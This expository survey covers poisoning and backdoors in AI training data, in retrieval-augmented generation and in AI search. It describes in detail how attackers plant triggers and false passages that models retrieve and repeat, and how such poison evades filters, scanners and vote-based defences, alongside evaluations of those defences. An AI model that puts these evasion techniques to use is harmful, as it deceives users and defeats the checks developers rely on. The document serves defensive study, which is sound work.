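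TraceGuard filters collections of images paired with text before training. It uses existing image and text models to compute six measures for each pair. Two test whether pairs with similar images also have similar text, and whether pairs with similar text also have similar images. Another finds phrases that recur across the corpus, and another tests whether deleting a phrase would make the text fit better with the text of similar images. TraceGuard ranks the pairs in several ways based on these measures and flags those near the top of several rankings. The number it removes depends on how clearly the flagged pairs stand apart from the rest, so the defender doesn't have to specify what share of the data is poisoned.

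Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The competing filter that removed the most poison removed 46.9% of it, along with 23.0% of the clean data. In 13 of the 19 cases, the measure of attack success was at most 1% after a model was trained on the filtered data.

High recall didn't always stop the attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack succeeded 94% of the time, slightly more often than with no filter. In a separate test of the same attack, removing all the poison reduced success to 1.6%, so the few poisoned examples the filter missed were enough for the attack to work.

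Low poison rates are a more serious problem for TraceGuard. Li, Xiao and colleagues varied the rate for one attack and found that TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. An attacker who posts on the public web would usually achieve a rate far below 5%. TraceGuard also can't establish whether a data set is poisoned, because it removes data from clean sets too. It removed 5–10% of clean data from a single source and 20% of a clean mixture of sources.

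The researchers also tested the method against attackers who designed poison with full knowledge of it. Recall fell to 1% for one attack, but the changes that hid the poison also weakened it, cutting its success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%. This supports the premise that effective poison has to share a pattern. Another attack evaded detection while losing less of its effectiveness. Varying its wording reduced recall to 13% and raised its success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

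### When the examples contain no visible evidence

The hardest case for a filter that reads examples one by one is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their basic experiment, in which researchers tell one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. The German-speaking models of Clarke and colleagues acquired their trait in the same way. None of the lists mentions cats or contains German, so a person or a judge who reads one has no reason to reject it.

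The effect has limits that also restrict an attacker. It works best when both models start from the same parameters, and Draganov and colleagues note that it nearly disappeared when researchers trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. This may be because a model that learns to reproduce the output of an altered copy of itself also becomes more like that copy in other ways. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's parameters may be at less risk. However, Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

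The attack in *Phantom Transfer* survived 11 data-level defences. Its success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples.

### Letting many models vote

A certified defence provably limits how much any poisoned item can affect the result, without trying to find the poison. In the partition method, the developer splits the training data into separate slices, using a fixed rule that assigns each item by its own content. The developer then trains one model on each slice and takes their most common answer to each question.

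Each added item falls into one slice, so it can change only the vote of the model trained on that slice. Suppose there are 1,000 slices, and the models vote 700 to 300 for answer A over answer B. Each vote that switches from A to B reduces A's lead of 400 by two, so an attacker would need at least 200 poisoned items to force a tie. With 199, A would still win by at least 501 to 499, whatever the items contained.

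The guarantee applies to one question at a time. If the models vote 520 to 480, it covers only 19 poisoned items. That limit is for added items; if an attacker alters an existing item so that the rule moves it to another slice, two models may change. The guarantee is also only that the answer would have been the same without the poison, so if honest sources are mostly wrong about something, the models will reliably be wrong too.

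Splitting the training data this way is impractical for a large pretraining run. The 20.7 trillion tokens used for JoyAI-LLM Flash would give each of 1,000 models about 20.7 billion. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, that would suit a model of around one billion parameters. The developer would have to run all 1,000 small models to answer each question, and none would be as capable as a single large model trained on all the data. Using fewer slices would allow larger models but weaken the guarantee.

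Voting is also hard to apply to text, because a thousand language models could write a thousand different correct paragraphs instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels as classifiers do. The models could vote on one token at a time, but then every token would need its own guarantee. The method is more realistic for small classifiers, and a version in which models vote over retrieved passages avoids having to train many models.

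### Scanning a trained model

Someone who has only the finished model can try to reconstruct its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three patterns in how backdoored models behave. First, a trigger disrupts the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next. The model processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output often becomes much less varied. Second, a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor and can repeat fragments of them when given only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation. Third, triggers are usually fuzzy, so part of one may be enough to activate the backdoor.

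The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, then picks out pieces and scores each by how strongly it produces these effects. It returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It requires no further training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but it does require the model's parameters.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models is a small sample for estimating the false alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Backdoors with varied output are harder to find. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most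 of the six models tested.

Microsoft's researchers tested the scanner only on backdoors they had planted. An attacker who knew about the scanner could try to remove the regularities it depends on, for example by training the model to ignore strings that resemble the trigger, which would make the backdoor less fuzzy. Ordinary clean training had this effect in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments. A backdoor activated by a topic may have no fixed string for the scanner to reconstruct.

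Finding something close to the trigger is easier than finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on two backdoored models that other researchers had released. For one, the method's top suggestions were strings and phrases closely related to the real trigger, and for the other they described the general kind of prompt involved. None of these suggestions activated either backdoor, but they would give an investigator who already had reason to suspect the model a good place to start.

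Researchers also look for backdoors in a model's internal activity. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to that activity to separate two kinds of case. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that could tell when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Given one such case and one normal case, they would correctly identify which was which more than 99% of the time. Some worked even though researchers had fitted them to general contrasts that didn't involve the trigger. But such a probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger appears, so it could let an operator block a bad response but can't show beforehand that a model is clean.

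The parts of a model that recognise a trigger may also differ from those that produce the response. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, on models with one and eight billion parameters that switched language when a prompt contained a trigger. The features distinguished prompts with the trigger from controls almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so the study is a better guide to analysing a known backdoor than to finding an unknown one.

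### Auditing behaviour

An audit tests what a model does. A backdoored model behaves normally unless a question contains the trigger, so even asking it many questions may not reveal the backdoor. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) also gave the auditor the fine-tuning data and the original model, both of which are available to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, running as an agent that could read the data, question both versions of the model and run tests. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

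The auditing method was tested on eight attacks from the literature and five harmless fine-tuned models, with 20 audits of each. In all eight attacks, the individual training examples looked harmless enough to pass content moderation.

| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
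| The training data | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and a test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| The same, with summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Asking the model questions was almost useless on its own. The auditor did much better when it could form a suspicion from the training data and test it on the model, for example by working out an unusual format in the examples and putting a harmful request in that format.

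The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain because the five harmless models received only 100 audits in total. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore means a single audit, and one or two unusual scores can change the result completely. At the same false-alarm rate, an auditor that had summaries of the data but couldn't run code had a detection rate of only 4.2%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the three best-equipped auditors all had detection rates between 57% and 61%, which is probably a fairer measure of their performance. Some false alarms were partly justified, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training and the auditor sometimes noticed this.

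False alarms are easier to handle when checking fine-tuning jobs than when checking a web corpus. If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were malicious, an auditor with these rates would flag about 19 jobs for each attack it caught. A company could have people check 19 jobs per attack, but not 44,000 documents per poisoned document.

Audits without the training data gave less clear results. Draganov and colleagues questioned models that had acquired a hidden preference and used another model to judge whether anything was wrong. The judge model flagged a problem in every evaluation of these models, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. Questioning worked substantially less well when the preference appeared only with a trigger. A more elaborate automated audit hardly distinguished the altered models from the clean one, with or without a trigger.

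### Models that the defenders had not built

In most of these tests, the same people planted the backdoor and looked for it. A contest run by the trading firm Jane Street was closer to a real defender's situation. The firm put backdoors into three versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and challenged the public to find them. Entrants could send prompts to the models and read their internal activity through an online service.

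*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes one entrant's search for three backdoor triggers. The entrant spent about a month trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity without finding any of them. On the last day, the entrant compared the models' parameters with those of the public original, which showed which components Jane Street had changed and which tokens the changes affected most. With help from another language model, the entrant guessed one trigger from those tokens but never found the other two.

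Strange behaviour was not a reliable sign of a backdoor in Jane Street's puzzle challenge. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the firm later told entrants that several oddities they had noticed, including unexpected German text, were unrelated to the backdoors. In a smaller practice model, the backdoor fired more widely than the firm had intended, so people could set it off without identifying the exact trigger.

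One entrant with little money and no previous experience of this work doesn't show what a well-equipped laboratory could do. The successful method also required a clean original for comparison. A company that fine-tunes a public model has one, but there may be no clean version if the poison entered during pretraining.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer can also skip detection and try to train any backdoor away. Ordinary further training is unreliable for this, but some specialised methods work better. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity in whatever way most encourages a bad behaviour that the developer has specified, and trains the model to behave well anyway. The developer doesn't have to specify the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method improved backdoor removal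 in the models tested.

It is hard to say how far such results extend. In their survey of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues tested defences designed for one stage against attacks from another and found that they rarely worked. The outcome also depended on the model's design and whether it had already had safety training.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't easily check whether removal has worked, because the model behaved normally in ordinary tests even before the attempt. If the developer knows when the suspect data arrived, it is safer to go back to a version of the model from before then and retrain without the data. If the poison entered early in pretraining, that would mean repeating most of the run.

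## Poisoned documents in retrieval systems

A false document can affect a retrieval system's answers as soon as the system indexes it, so an attacker doesn't have to wait for a training run. Scanning the model for backdoors won't reveal the document. Researchers have mostly studied documents that contain false claims rather than commands, and asked whether a handful of them among millions can determine the answer to a question the attacker has chosen.

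### How a passage reaches the model

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits its documents into passages, often of about 100 words. An encoder, usually a small neural network, turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the encoder to give texts on the same subject similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and scores every passage against it. A common score is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The system then gives the model the question and the k passages with the highest scores.

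Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6). A passage at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and passages at (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0.8 and 0.6. With k = 2, the model sees the passages that scored 0.96 and 0.8. If an attacker adds a passage at (0.8, 0.6), it scores 1.0 and replaces the one that scored 0.8. The attacker only has to beat the k-th best score, so even a database of millions of passages gives little protection if few of them are about the question.

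### The retrieval and generation conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. Let D be the clean database, G the planted passages, and E(Q; D ∪ G) the k passages that the system selects for question Q. Then

answer = LLM(Q, E(Q; D ∪ G))

The planted passages appear in this expression only inside E, so a passage that the system doesn't select cannot affect the answer. This gives the retrieval condition: the passage must be among the top k. The generation condition is that the model, once it has the passage, must give the attacker's answer. For a single planted passage, the chance of success is roughly

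P(system selects the passage) × P(model gives the attacker's answer, if selected)

Zou and colleagues designed passages both to be retrieved and to make the model give the attacker's answer, and 97% of their attacks succeeded. Simpler attacks that neglected one of these conditions did worse. Passages that only repeated the question took every retrieved place but produced the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. Strings computed to control the model's output were never retrieved, and 2% of those attacks succeeded. False passages written without regard to retrieval took 48% of the places, and 69% of those attacks succeeded.

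### Five planted passages per question

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then plants five passages in the database. In the black-box version, the attacker can't see the database or query the retriever or the model. Each passage repeats the question, which brings its vector close to the question's, and gives the false answer in fluent prose written by another language model.

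| Database | Passages | Attack success with PaLM 2 | Attack success with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 91% | 92% |

The researchers attacked 100 questions per database and counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared in the output. Success rates across eight models were 88–99%. On a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rates were 94–100%. The attack succeeded less often, 52–72% of the time, against an agent that could search several times.

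The main results depend on a set-up that favours the attacker. The system retrieved five passages and the researchers planted five, so on Natural Questions 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned, and the model usually saw no correct one. The results therefore mostly measure whether a model follows its sources when they all agree, which is what a RAG system is designed to do.

Zou and colleagues also tested four defences. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect, because every planted passage was different. A filter for unnatural text could not catch most of the poisoned passages without rejecting a large share of the clean ones. The fourth defence was to retrieve more passages, so that clean ones outnumbered poisoned ones. With 50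 passages, of which about 10% were poisoned, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. This is probably more worrying than the higher rates above, because the model had plenty of clean text alongside the false claim.

### One passage against several

Two later attacks plant a single passage per question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced CorruptRAG in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Its passage describes the correct answer as outdated and presents a false one as the latest information. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer, which is usually easy to find. With five retrieved passages, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84–98% of questions across three databases and four OpenAI models. Success rates were similar when the system retrieved as many as 30 passages.

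Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that PoisonedRAG works only when poisoned passages outnumber correct ones, though in their own results the black-box version still succeeded on 52–83% of questions with one planted passage. One reason may be that there are often few correct passages to outnumber. For most of the 50 ordinary questions they examined, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the right answer.

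*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) targets harder questions, which require the model to connect several facts. The poisoned passage covers every part of the question, whereas honest sources may each cover only part. It also attributes the false answer to a respected institution and gives it a recent date. Across six models, the attack's average success rate was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. This study also counted any output containing the false answer as a success, so the total could include replies that mentioned the answer only to reject it.

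Chang and colleagues tested the value of these signs of authority in a separate experiment. They gave models a mixture of correct and false documents for 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without looking anything up.

| Share of documents that were correct | GPT-4o fooled by plain falsehoods | GPT-4o fooled by falsehoods with signs of authority |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| 67% | 7.6% | 43.5% |
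| 75% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

Adding correct documents almost eliminated the effect of plain falsehoods but did much less against falsehoods that cited an authority. GPT-4o's answers evidently depended on how authoritative and recent a source appeared as well as on how many sources agreed, because counting alone would have made the correct documents equally effective against both kinds of falsehood. An attacker can fake signs of both authority and recency.

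### Guessing the question

In all these experiments, the attacker knew what the user would ask. The exact wording had little effect. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the questions, success rates changed by at most six percentage points. But when the user had already discussed the subject for three rounds, the success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 54% on MS-MARCO.

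An attacker may know only part of a user's question. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, studied how poisoning affects search results in that case. For 162 long scientific queries, they built poison around two randomly chosen terms from each query, about a fifth of its usable terms. The poison still appeared in the results for 39.5% of the queries. They did not test whether a model would base its answer on it. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes an attack designed to work without advance knowledge of users' questions.

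A poisoned passage has little effect outside its subject. Zou and colleagues asked a system containing black-box poison 1,000 unrelated questions. The system retrieved planted passages for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An attacker who wants to mislead people on many subjects therefore needs many passages. The narrow effect also means that an operator who checks a random sample of answers would almost certainly miss the attack.

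### Getting past the rest of the system

Working systems are often more complicated than the ones in these experiments. Many split long documents automatically, and the attacker can't choose where the cuts fall. *Confundo* (2026) reports that earlier attacks become much weaker when a cut separates the parts of a planted text. It also warns against relying on this for protection, because an attacker can design poisoned text to withstand the splitting.

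Some systems combine vector search with keyword search. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), this combination blocked every attack that used two documents optimised against the vector search. Such text can have the right vector without containing the words a keyword search looks for. Poison that uses the question's own words can rank highly in both searches. Sung and colleagues obtained their 39.5% figure with a combined search.

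*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for reranking, in which a first search produces a list of candidates, a reranker reorders them, and only the top few reach the model. A planted passage has to rank well at both stages. This should stop text that matches a question only superficially, but a reranker favors a planted passage that is fluent and directly answers the question. Zou and colleagues found something similar with CRAG, which assesses the quality of retrieved passages before using them. PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 74–78% of questions because the planted passages were relevant, even though they were false.

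The attacker also needs a way to put the passage in the database. Anyone can try to edit a public wiki, and Carlini and colleagues' method of getting false edits into Wikipedia snapshots would work equally well against a RAG system built from one. A company archive is harder to reach from outside, and Zou and colleagues assume that an insider would add the passage. But outsiders can write to an archive that automatically files incoming email or customer reports. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their attack on private collections with strict access controls. A system that searches the live web has the least control over who can write, though the attacker must compete for a high ranking with everyone else who wants one, including propagandists and marketers.

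Most experiments leave out competition between attackers. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) cites recent benchmarks suggesting that success rates measured with a single attacker can be misleading when several people try to poison the same subject. Two attackers who plant different false answers may partly cancel each other out, although the user could still receive a wrong answer.

### A newer model and different designs

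In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested CorruptRAG on GPT-5-mini, a newer model than those in the original experiments. The test used 921 questions from Natural Questions for which an ordinary search found a correct passage in the top ten, and added one poisoned passage for each question. An attack counted as successful only if the system gave the false answer without also giving the correct one.

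Korn compared four designs. Basic RAG searches once and answers. An agent can search again and open individual documents. A recursive language model writes code to examine a much larger collection, typically about 2,600 passages, and calls itself on parts of that collection. In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then argue about the answer. The success rates below cover only questions that a system answered correctly without poison and for which it retrieved the poisoned passage.

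| Design | Accuracy without poison | Success of a plain falsehood | Success of CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |

The newer model gave little protection by itself, since CorruptRAG still succeeded against basic RAG on about four in five questions. The system's design mattered much more. An agent can look for corroboration, which helped greatly against plain falsehoods but less against CorruptRAG. When the agent answered wrongly, it repeated some of the attack's language about outdated or incorrect sources 63% of the time.

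The recursive model was the most resistant but also the slowest, with a median of 79.5 seconds per question compared with 6.4 for basic RAG. It also had far more clean text to read, so Korn cannot tell whether it reasoned better about the contradiction or whether the poison was a smaller part of what it read. The debate design failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without poison, possibly in part because Korn's version performed well below the original.

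These results can also be used to check the two conditions. With basic RAG, the system retrieved the plain falsehood for about 61.5% of questions and gave the false answer in 52.1% of those cases. Multiplying these rates gives 32.0%, close to the measured overall success rate of 32.8%. The system retrieved CorruptRAG's passage almost every time, and the attack's overall success rate was 83.0%. Korn attributes 18.0 points of the 50.2-point difference between the two success rates to better retrieval and 32.2 to more persuasive wording. Improving the search alone would therefore leave most of CorruptRAG's advantage in place.

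GPT-5-mini is a small model, and larger ones may behave differently. Korn cites a benchmark of 13 attacks in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude models were much more resistant than others, so the choice of model can matter too.

### Filtering suspicious passages

A filter examines each retrieved passage and removes those that look poisoned before the model sees them. Papers on these filters often report nearly perfect detection, but Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that many of the filters were tested on poisoned passages that were easy to detect. PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage, and few unpoisoned passages contain the user's question word for word.

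Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93% of them. A filter called RAGuard, which had missed 19.1% of the original passages, missed 76.3% of the edited ones. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, at least eight used poisoned passages that contained the question, and another five used passages with a different detectable feature, such as unusual length or repeated text. Twelve of the 21 did not report how often the defence, as deployed, would reject clean passages.

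An operator could reject passages that share too many words with the question. Sung and colleagues found that this can remove poison built from the full question but risks making ordinary searches much worse, because good passages also share words with the question.

A language model can detect poisoned passages that contain commands, but it doesn't reliably detect ones that make false claims. In a test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a language model detector caught 95% of passages containing injected instructions and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. With CorruptRAG, which uses false claims instead of instructions, it caught 10% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones.

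### Checking whether sources agree

Other defences compare passages with one another. The first stage of TrustRAG looks for groups of suspiciously similar passages, since passages planted about the same question tend to resemble each other. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, it caught all the poisoned passages in a medical collection. When they added meaningless filler to bring those passages up to normal length, it missed 82.7% of them. Such methods are also poorly suited to attacks that plant only one passage, because there is no group to detect.

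A system can instead look for contradictions and keep the largest set of passages that are consistent with each other. When Kumar and Sahaym ran a defence of this type on four collections, it rejected 42% of clean passages. Honest sources often disagree, or appear to, because they use different dates, definitions or levels of detail.

AstuteRAG compares the retrieved passages with what the model learned in training. InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages support its answer. Chang and colleagues present their attack as effective against both defences, and it did outperform earlier attacks. But both defences considerably reduced its success rate. Averaged over the six models and three databases, the rate was 82% with no defence, 42% with InstructRAG and 33% with AstuteRAG. AstuteRAG should work best for familiar facts. It can do little for last week's news or a company's internal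 figures, because the model has no learned information to compare with the passages, and looking up such information is a common reason for using retrieval.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When somebody notices a wrong answer, the operator can try to find the passage responsible and delete it. This is much easier than tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, because the system can record which passages it retrieved. If it used ten passages for that answer, the operator has only those ten to check.

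An obvious way to find a poisoned passage is to remove one passage at a time and see whether the answer changes. This works when there is only one poisoned passage. If an attacker has planted five that all support the same false answer, removing any one leaves the other four, so the answer stays the same and the test identifies none of them. The operator can instead have the model answer from each passage alone and set aside those that produce the false answer, though these may include a legitimate source that contains an error.

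Researchers have built more elaborate tools. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin look for the poisoned texts behind a reported wrong answer, *Needle-in-RAG* looks for the span of characters responsible, and *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) uses the influence of individual tokens. Some of their test data has the same weakness as the data for filters. Kumar and Sahaym checked the texts used to evaluate RAGOrigin and found the target question in all 500 poisoned texts and none of the 9,500 clean ones. A simple text search for the question would have separated the two groups perfectly, so strong results on that data don't show how well tracing would work against a more careful attacker.

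Tracing can protect later users, but not the one who received the wrong answer.

### Answering from each passage separately

In basic RAG, one planted passage can affect how the model reads all the others, for instance by calling them outdated. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a certified defence that prevents this by giving the model one passage at a time. The model answers from that passage alone or says that it doesn't know, and the system then combines the answers. The logic is the same as voting between models trained on separate slices of data, but this defence needs only one model.

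The simplest version handles multiple-choice questions and picks the answer with the most votes. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages. Eight lead to the correct answer, one to a wrong answer, and one leads the model to abstain. An attacker replaces some of the correct passages with ones that support the same wrong answer.

| Correct passages replaced | Votes for the correct answer | Votes for the wrong answer |
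|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |

With c correct votes and w wrong ones, the correct answer survives r replacements if

c − r > w + r, or r < (c − w) / 2

Here (8 − 1) / 2 = 3.5, so the correct answer is safe against three replacements but not four. Making the planted passages more persuasive does not change this, because each affects only one vote.

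An attacker who can add passages but not alter existing ones may have a harder task. New passages push out the lowest-ranked ones, which may not be the correct ones. If the wrong and abstaining passages were both among the bottom four, four additions would leave six correct votes against four, so the correct answer would still win.

Free-text answers can word the same thing differently, such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest", so Xiang and colleagues extract keywords from each answer, count each keyword at most once per answer, and discard the rare ones. The model then writes its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. In another version, the model reads each passage separately, and the probabilities it gives each possible next token are added up across passages. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total.

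They tested these methods with ten passages from Google Search, one of which the attacker controlled. On multiple-choice questions, Mistral-7B was correct 81% of the time without an attack, and for 71% of questions they could prove that no single planted passage would make the answer wrong. On questions about recent news that required short written answers, the keyword method was correct 71% of the time, with a guarantee for 38% of questions, while basic RAG was correct 69% of the time, with no guarantee.

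The guaranteed figures are lower bounds, and the system did much better against actual attacks. On the same news questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 80% with basic RAG to 15% with the keyword method, and accuracy stayed at 72%. Depending on the method and task, answering took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as with basic RAG.

The researchers needed clean passages and known correct answers to prove these guarantees. An operator who sees a five-to-four vote in daily use has neither. The passages may already include poison, and the operator cannot tell from the vote which side it is on.

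### When only one passage has the answer

Voting protects the correct answer only if several passages contain it. Suppose one passage out of ten has the answer and the other nine lead the model to abstain. Without an attack, the correct answer wins one vote to none. A single planted passage ties the vote, and if it displaces the correct passage, the false answer wins. Xiang and colleagues regard this as a limit on any defence that relies on the retrieved text alone, since a person with one true source and one false one would have no basis for choosing between them.

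Even without an attacker, the keyword method can discard a correct answer that only one passage supports, such as a new finding that only one source has reported. With the method's settings for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers that aren't abstentions, or in three answers if a fifth would be more than three. If all ten passages produce some answer, a keyword must appear in at least two, so the system discards a correct keyword that appears only once. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' sample, most questions had fewer than three supporting passages among the top five, which suggests that thin support is common.

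Questions that require several facts cause a related problem. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither alone is enough to say where the film's director was born. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and voting on each. Another option is to group the passages and take one vote per group. Groups of three recovered all seven points of accuracy that one method had lost on the news questions. But ten passages make only four such groups, so fewer planted passages are enough to win the vote.

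*PRA-RAG* (2026) uses overlapping groups instead. In its default test, the system retrieves eight passages, one of them poisoned, and draws several random sets of three before combining the results. The poisoned passage appears in 21 of the 56 possible sets, so most sets are clean. With two poisoned passages, 36 of the sets, a majority, would contain at least one.

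## False web pages and AI search answers

Voting requires several passages that support the correct answer, and the open web often doesn't have them. AI search assistants, such as ChatGPT with web search or the AI Overviews above Google's results, search a web where anyone can publish, and for many questions no reliable source has written an answer.

A data void is a question that few reliable pages answer. Golebiewski and boyd described data voids in 2019 as a weakness of search engines, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to chatbots that search. Suppose an assistant reads the ten highest-ranked pages. If hundreds of honest pages answer the question, a planted page has to outrank nearly all of them to be read, and then up to nine others contradict it. If no honest page answers the question, the planted page may only need to be in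 the search index, and no other page contradicts it. Good coverage makes a planted page less likely to be retrieved, but it isn't complete protection. In laboratory tests, a single retrieved passage that described other sources as outdated often beat several correct ones.

### Planted pages

The easiest way to find a data void is to invent the subject. In early 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his little-visited personal website about the technology journalists who were best at eating hot dogs. It described a contest in South Dakota that never happened and ranked him first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says Google and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact within 24 hours. He also invented a set of traffic police famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording,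 Google's AI Overview described two of the officers by name. Google and OpenAI had told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried the same thing with a page claiming she had won a later contest in Paris, but the assistant she tested still named Germain as champion. By then his BBC article and several blog posts had mentioned his claim, and he thinks they made it rank higher, even though the BBC article said it was untrue. If he is right, exposing the hoax made it harder to displace. Germain's demonstration did not include repeated trials, so it shows that a planted page can work but not how often.

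An attacker who wants to do harm needs a topic that people will ask about but that few reliable sources cover. Breaking news can provide one for a few hours or days. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which was linked to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

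### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected large-scale attempt to do this is the Pravda network, a group of websites that automatically copy and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites. Hardly anyone read them. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The sites had no search function, and scrolling was unreliable. The paper concluded that the sites were probably meant for software, and called the technique LLM grooming, which means mass-producing false narratives online to change what language models write.

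They also considered two other motives, which could coexist with the first. The network may want to fill the web with its stories so that people and other publishers come across them, or to make the stories more believable by repeating them in many places. The design of the sites gives little reason to favor one motive over another, since a cheap automated site would probably look neglected whatever its purpose.

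The usual estimate of the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is also uncertain because it is extrapolated from ten sites, each observed for 48 hours in early 2025. One site published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The researchers thought their estimate was too low, because the American site, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours.

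There is better evidence that people working for Russia want to influence AI systems. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian organisation. The plans included reference websites meant to be collected into AI data sets and more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. They don't show that the pages changed any model's answers.

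### Why the audits disagree

The claim that grooming works rests largely on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. The auditors tested 15 false claims and worded at least some of their questions as if the claim were true, such as "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (Daily Declaration, 2025).

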